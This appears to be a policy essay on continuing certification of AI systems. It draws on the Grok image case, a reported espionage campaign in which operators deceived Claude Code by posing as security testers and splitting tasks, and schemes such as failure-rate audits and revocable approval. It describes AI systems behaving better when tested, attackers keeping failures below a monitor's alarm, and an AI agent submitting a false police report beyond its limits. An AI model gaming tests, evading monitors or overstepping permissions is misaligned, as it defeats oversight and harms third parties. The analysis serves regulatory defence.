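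The ban also does not cover most of the people who made the requests. It prohibits use only by a deployer acting for this purpose, and private users are not deployers. If a man uses AI on his home computer to undress a colleague in a photo, the AI Act does not apply to him, though criminal law may.

When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the AI Act's preamble makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining the system. Enforcement against Grok may therefore start with X's risk assessment reports, which do not cover Grok. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act itself.

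The first evidence suggests that compliance is poor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

Ten sites received a realistic photo of a person who does not exist. None rejected it for its content, and six displayed a nude result for free. The ban protects identifiable people, so these results do not prove a breach. Mantzarlis suggests legal protection for testing with photos that people donate for the purpose. Regulators would need something like this to enforce the ban, and an assessor could use the same photos before release.

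### Espionage through Claude Code accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

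The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and helping to test defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless without the full context.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems and trained better classifiers, the automated filters that flag malicious activity.

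### The dual-use problem

Security testing is dual-use work, meaning the same skills and actions can protect people or harm them. Suppose a hospital hires a security company to look for weaknesses in its network. The company's employees will ask Claude to examine the hospital's systems, explain the results and check whether a weakness is real. A spy who wants the hospital's records can make the same requests. Only the security company has a contract with the hospital, and Claude has no access to that contract.

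A model could refuse all such requests, but honest testers would then lose a useful tool while well-funded attackers looked for another one. The Grok case does not involve a comparable dilemma, because legitimate users lose very little when a model refuses to undress strangers in images.

A single request to examine a server looks ordinary. Someone who sees all the requests in an operation against 30 unrelated organisations in several countries may become suspicious, though large security companies also have many clients. To be certain, they would need to know who the customer is and whether the targets have agreed.

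An assessor could have foreseen the false claim to be a security tester, because it is an obvious excuse. Before release, the assessor could have posed as an invented security company and recorded whether Claude asked for evidence of permission. But a model that refuses every impostor may also refuse every honest tester, so testing the provider's monitoring would be more useful. The assessor could spread a simulated campaign over several accounts and measure how long the provider takes to connect them, which would not require predicting what a real group will type.

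### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Ars Technica reported the day after the announcement that outside researchers questioned how much the AI had contributed. Some did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users do. Others, including the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the share of work attributed to the AI.

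Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic's report noted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

These are good reasons to distrust the 80–90% figure, which is hard to define and comes from a company that benefits when its product seems powerful. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the misuse happened, since it does not flatter Anthropic to say that customers lied about their purpose and Claude helped them.

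Closing an account may achieve little if its operator has thousands of others. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. In total, the accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each, which could pass for an ordinary programmer's use. As with the espionage, the pattern only becomes clear when someone links the accounts.

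### What each kind of check could have seen

| | Grok images | Claude Code espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Grok undresses real people on request | Claude accepts an unproven claim to be a security tester |
| Monitoring of accounts | Sexualised images, and a sudden rise in their number | One group working against about 30 organisations |
| Checks on identity | Who requested an image, but not whether its subject agreed | Whether the security company exists, but not whether the targets hired it |

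Testing before release was the best remedy for Grok because it could have prevented the first image. Monitoring would have been the second best. The number of images rose from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000, which would have been hard for anyone at X to miss. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record use of the network without mentioning the images. The company was slow to act on information it already had, taking eight days from Musk's post to impose its first restriction.

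Monitoring was more important against the espionage, and it partly worked. Anthropic found and stopped the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Monitoring also has a drawback for honest customers, because a provider that looks for patterns across accounts has to analyse their requests too. A company testing its own unreleased product may not want that.

Identity checks would deter some ordinary users. X knew more about its paying users because they had given it payment details, and people may hesitate to request an illegal image under their own name. But under X's first restriction, anyone willing to pay could continue for another week.

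A state-backed group can set up a company with a website, a bank account and employees. If a provider reserves its strongest hacking tools for vetted customers, getting access to them becomes slower and more expensive for such a group, but not impossible. The provider could also ask for written permission from the organisation the customer wants to test, such as a bank, and confirm it with that organisation directly.

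## Proposals for approval that continues after release

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an AI summit in Dublin that the year's break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots". He called for a dynamic certification process that would be proportionate to the risks detected and adapt quickly as the technology develops, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). He wanted an international body to set the standards, but a flexible one, so that regulation would not slow innovation.

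According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called at the same summit for safety laws, "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries, and "safety brakes" that let people slow or stop an AI system, especially one that controls critical infrastructure.

Hassabis had published a more detailed plan in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a US standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the US market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a public agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to block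 unsafe models.

Certification that adapts could mean better tests for the next model, or continued checks on a model that people already use. The July plan, as Axios describes it, is mainly about tests before release. Better tests would help with future models but would not reveal that a model approved last year had become easy to manipulate. To address this, a regulator could approve planned changes in advance, tie approval to a failure rate and an expiry date, let a monitor revoke approval, or approve a system only with particular permissions and users.

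### Changes approved in advance

Software that reads lung scans can become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. The maker could retrain it, but in the EU a retrained version may need a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes.

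The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of the plan: a description of the changes, a protocol with criteria that each change must meet, and an assessment of benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

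Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who don't. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The manufacturer also had to check that the update was no worse than the original for particular groups of patients. The FDA could agree to all these conditions before the new version existed.

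Approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes partly solves the problem that a certificate describes only one version of a product. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and the manufacturer runs the tests itself. Few manufacturers have used this option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). A proposed reform of EU medical device law would introduce similar plans, which the AI Act already allows through its exception for planned changes.

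Requiring the new version to match the old one also gives no more assurance than the evidence for the old one supports. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the FDA's main route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may have had little clinical testing.

Recalls suggest that clinical validation matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Devices without reported clinical validation had significantly more recalls per device, and larger ones, according to a summary in *PROACTIVE-AI*. That later project built a model to predict recalls and found that the most useful predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. It used the data that Lee and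 colleagues had compiled, so it provides little independent confirmation of their findings.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also links missing information on clinical studies to a higher risk of voluntary recall, although it found few devices that had formally left the market. This does not prove that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, because manufacturers that test thoroughly may also write better software. Still, the pattern suggests that checks before release can catch some faults that would otherwise appear afterwards. Regulators would probably be wrong to adopt change plans as a substitute for clinical evidence.

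### Approval as a failure rate

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, John deVadoss proposes that a certificate should state how often a system may fail, with what confidence the claim holds, for which uses, and until when. It should also name a fallback to replace the system when the approval lapses.

Suppose the provider of the CV-scoring tool claims that it misreads fewer than 5% of applications, and an auditor has people check 400 of its results. With the settings that deVadoss uses, the tool passes if it misread at most 11 of them, or 2.75%. The limit is below 5% to allow for luck. A tool that misreads 5% of applications would get about 20 of the 400 wrong on average, and its chance of passing is at most 2.5%. A tool that misreads 2% would pass about 89% of the time, so roughly one audit in nine would wrongly reject it.

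The certificate could then read:

*This version misreads fewer than 5% of applications for shop jobs, at 97.5% confidence, for the next 10,000 applications. After that, recruiters will read every application until the tool passes a new audit.*

This is far more informative than a CE mark. It also has precedents, such as the standard US airworthiness certificate, which stays in effect only while the aircraft receives the required maintenance.

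But the 5% is an average, so it depends on the mix of applications the tool reads. If it misreads 2% of English applications and 12% of German ones, the average is 3% when a tenth of the applications are German but 7% when half are. To pass, a provider could declare the mix with fewer German applications. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with actual use and charging the provider for the difference, much as the EU plans to correct official car emissions figures with data from the road. In simulations without this charge, unacceptable systems got a certificate 46% of the time. A sufficiently high charge reduced this to 0.2%.

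A system might also behave better when it recognises a test. Under the proposed remedy, the auditor secretly chooses a sample of real tasks in advance and judges the results afterwards. The auditor publishes a sealed record of the choice beforehand so that nobody can swap the sample later. In one simulation, a system had a true failure rate of 6%, but it recognised every test and failed 60% less often there. It passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time and the secret one 0.2%.

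This is probably the most useful idea in the proposal, but it requires someone to read what people send. Applicants might accept that an auditor will see some of their CVs, particularly with the names removed, but people who tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may object. Whoever judges the results must also be independent, and deVadoss concedes that the method fails if the provider controls the judging.

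Finding rare problems this way takes a large sample. If a system fails on 15% of tasks in a group that makes up 1% of all tasks, and on 2% of the rest, an audit of 400 tasks would still approve it 85% of the time. Checking that group separately would take a random sample of about 31,200 tasks, because only about 312 of them would belong to the group.

CVs with hidden instructions could easily be such a group. An assessor who suspects this can write 312 manipulated CVs instead of waiting for them to turn up, which makes the test practical. But the resulting failure rate applies only to attacks like the ones the assessor wrote. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a related certificate and acknowledges this limit. Its method treats failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do, and excludes malicious attacks.

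Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before testing. This would close a gap in the AI Act, which lets providers choose their own thresholds. It would also create a lot of work for regulators, who would have to decide what is tolerable for each use, such as how many wrong rejections in recruitment or missed tumours in radiology.

### Approval that a monitor can revoke

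An expiry date limits how long a bad approval lasts, but an attacker who waits until the system is certified could still do a lot of harm before the approval expires. Singh proved a lower bound on that harm and also designed a monitor that permanently ends the approval once failures become too frequent to be explained by chance.

The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every task. Suppose a system normally fails 10% of the time, and the monitor is meant to detect a rise to 50%. A failure is five times as likely at 50% as at 10%, so each failure multiplies the score by 5. Each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the alarm is set at 20 and the first two tasks fail, the score reaches 25 and the alarm goes off. A failure, a success and another failure bring the score to about 14, so the system keeps running. A system that never exceeds its normal failure rate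 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever setting off this alarm.

An attacker who knows this rule can keep the failure rate just too low to trigger the alarm. If the attacker makes 25% of tasks fail, the score tends to shrink, even though failures are two and a half times as common as normal. Singh's monitor therefore calculates many scores, each designed to detect a different failure rate, and uses their average. In this case, the score designed for 25% would tend to grow and eventually raise the average enough to set off the alarm.

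Singh tested the monitor in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the current score. Average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment, and the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments. It raised no false alarms in 48 comparison runs without an attack. A simpler monitor that tracked only one failure rate allowed 4.71 violations on average.

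Much of the improvement came from a drop in the average number of completed tasks, from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original violation rate of 50%, that drop alone would have reduced violations to about 6. The rest came from a lower violation rate among the tasks that ran, about 31%, presumably because the attacker held back to avoid an alarm.

The monitor raises an alarm only after failures have happened, and it can't undo the harm they caused. The attacker's 3.81 violations occurred before or at the moment of revocation. A bank may be able to recover a misdirected payment, but a company can't make a stolen list of patients confidential again. If a single failure would be intolerable, a bank or hospital needs a restriction that prevents it, such as a delay before large payments go out.

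Someone also has to notice each failure. In the simulations, software checked whether each task had ended in a violation. Monitoring that relied on victims' reports might record nothing if attackers exploited a flaw like EchoLeak in Copilot.

Revoking approval can also cause problems. An outsider who can make a hospital's system fail could deliberately trigger the alarm and force the staff back to paper. Even without sabotage, someone must do the work that the system no longer does. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. A monitor reduced failures from about 220 to 41. But if the burden of doing a task by hand was more than about a fifth of the harm from a failure, keeping the faulty system would have been better overall. When the failure rate rose only to 8%, the monitor detected the increase in just 45% of runs.

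A regulator who counts only failures would see every shutdown as an improvement and overlook the harm it can do. Shutting down a tool that sorts job applications mostly means paying people to read them, but shutting down a system that detects strokes could lead to deaths in a hospital with too few radiologists. It would be sensible for Smith's safety brakes to include slowing a system down, which may be better than permanently revoking its approval where the fallback is poor.

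### Approval of a model with its permissions and users

The same model can either draft emails for a person to check or send emails on its own. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that one approval should not cover both uses, because a model that sends emails on its own can do much more damage.

Brinsa's main example is an incident with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a police tip form and submitted a false report of someone seen near the scene. A spam filter stopped the report before it reached investigators. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms. Software that let the model read pages but not submit anything would have blocked the report, even though nobody had thought of police tip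 forms.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* turns this idea into a formal scheme. A regulator would assess the model together with its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the technical controls and the intended use. The regulator would then approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions, such as a human veto over certain decisions. A hospital or an insurer could check the certificate electronically, and the issuer could revoke it after a serious incident.

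The scheme's numerical scoring is less convincing. It rates each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and requires a minimum score on each. There is no agreed way to measure alignment on such a scale. The paper also defines a higher risk score as more expected harm, so requiring a minimum would favour dangerous systems unless the risk scale were reversed. A checklist of permitted actions and tested controls would be more useful, though less ambitious.

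An approval can also depend on who the users are. In June 2026, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios reports that OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it publicly in July after further tests and negotiations. According to Anthropic's November announcement, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

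Vetting lets a hospital's security team use abilities that would be dangerous in a free consumer account. It also lets the developer, or a government without settled rules, decide which companies get the best tools. A small, little-known security firm might wait longer for access than a large competitor. Vetting an organisation also does not guarantee that all its employees are honest. Some police officers, for example, have misused licence-plate readers.

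Whoever issues the approval also needs evidence that the developer does not control. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand. Anthropic has not explained why. The institute had caught the previous model trying to get harmful code into a real developer's project, but it could not insist on testing the next one. A certification law would have to give assessors the right to insist on testing, or the developer would decide when an independent check takes place.

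### Reach and experience so far

| Design | Prompt manipulation | Misuse by authorised users | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Indirectly, by letting a provider improve its filters without a new application | No | Real medical devices, but a minority of AI devices |
| Failure rate with an expiry date | Only attacks like those in the sample | Only if the reviewer can recognise it | Simulations |
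| Revocation by a monitor | Yes, if someone detects the first successful attacks | Only if someone reports it as a failure | Simulations |
| Approval of the whole arrangement | Yes, by limiting what a successful attack can do | Partly, through conditions on access and supervision | Commercial use of vetted access; the formal scheme is only a proposal |

Change plans could be particularly helpful against prompt manipulation if regulators extended them to assistants such as Copilot. A provider could get advance approval to update its filters every week, as long as each update passed the old attack tests and still let ordinary requests through. This would spare customers the choice between a certified product and a repaired one, which some of Infineon's customers may have faced.

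Only approval of the whole arrangement does much to address a police officer who uses a plate reader to look up an ex-wife, since neither an accuracy audit nor a monitor would record a failure. A regulator could approve the plate reader for a particular police department on condition that an independent reviewer checks a sample of searches each month. If the department stopped sending in the results, its approval would lapse. This condition places a duty on the officer's employer, which an assessment of the product alone cannot do.

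It would also multiply the regulator's work. If 5,000 departments bought the same plate reader, the regulator would have to assess 5,000 arrangements rather than one product. To avoid this, it could approve a standard arrangement once, let departments declare that they follow it, and inspect a few dozen a year without notice. Some departments would make false declarations, but they would risk losing access to the cameras if an inspector found that nobody had reviewed the searches.
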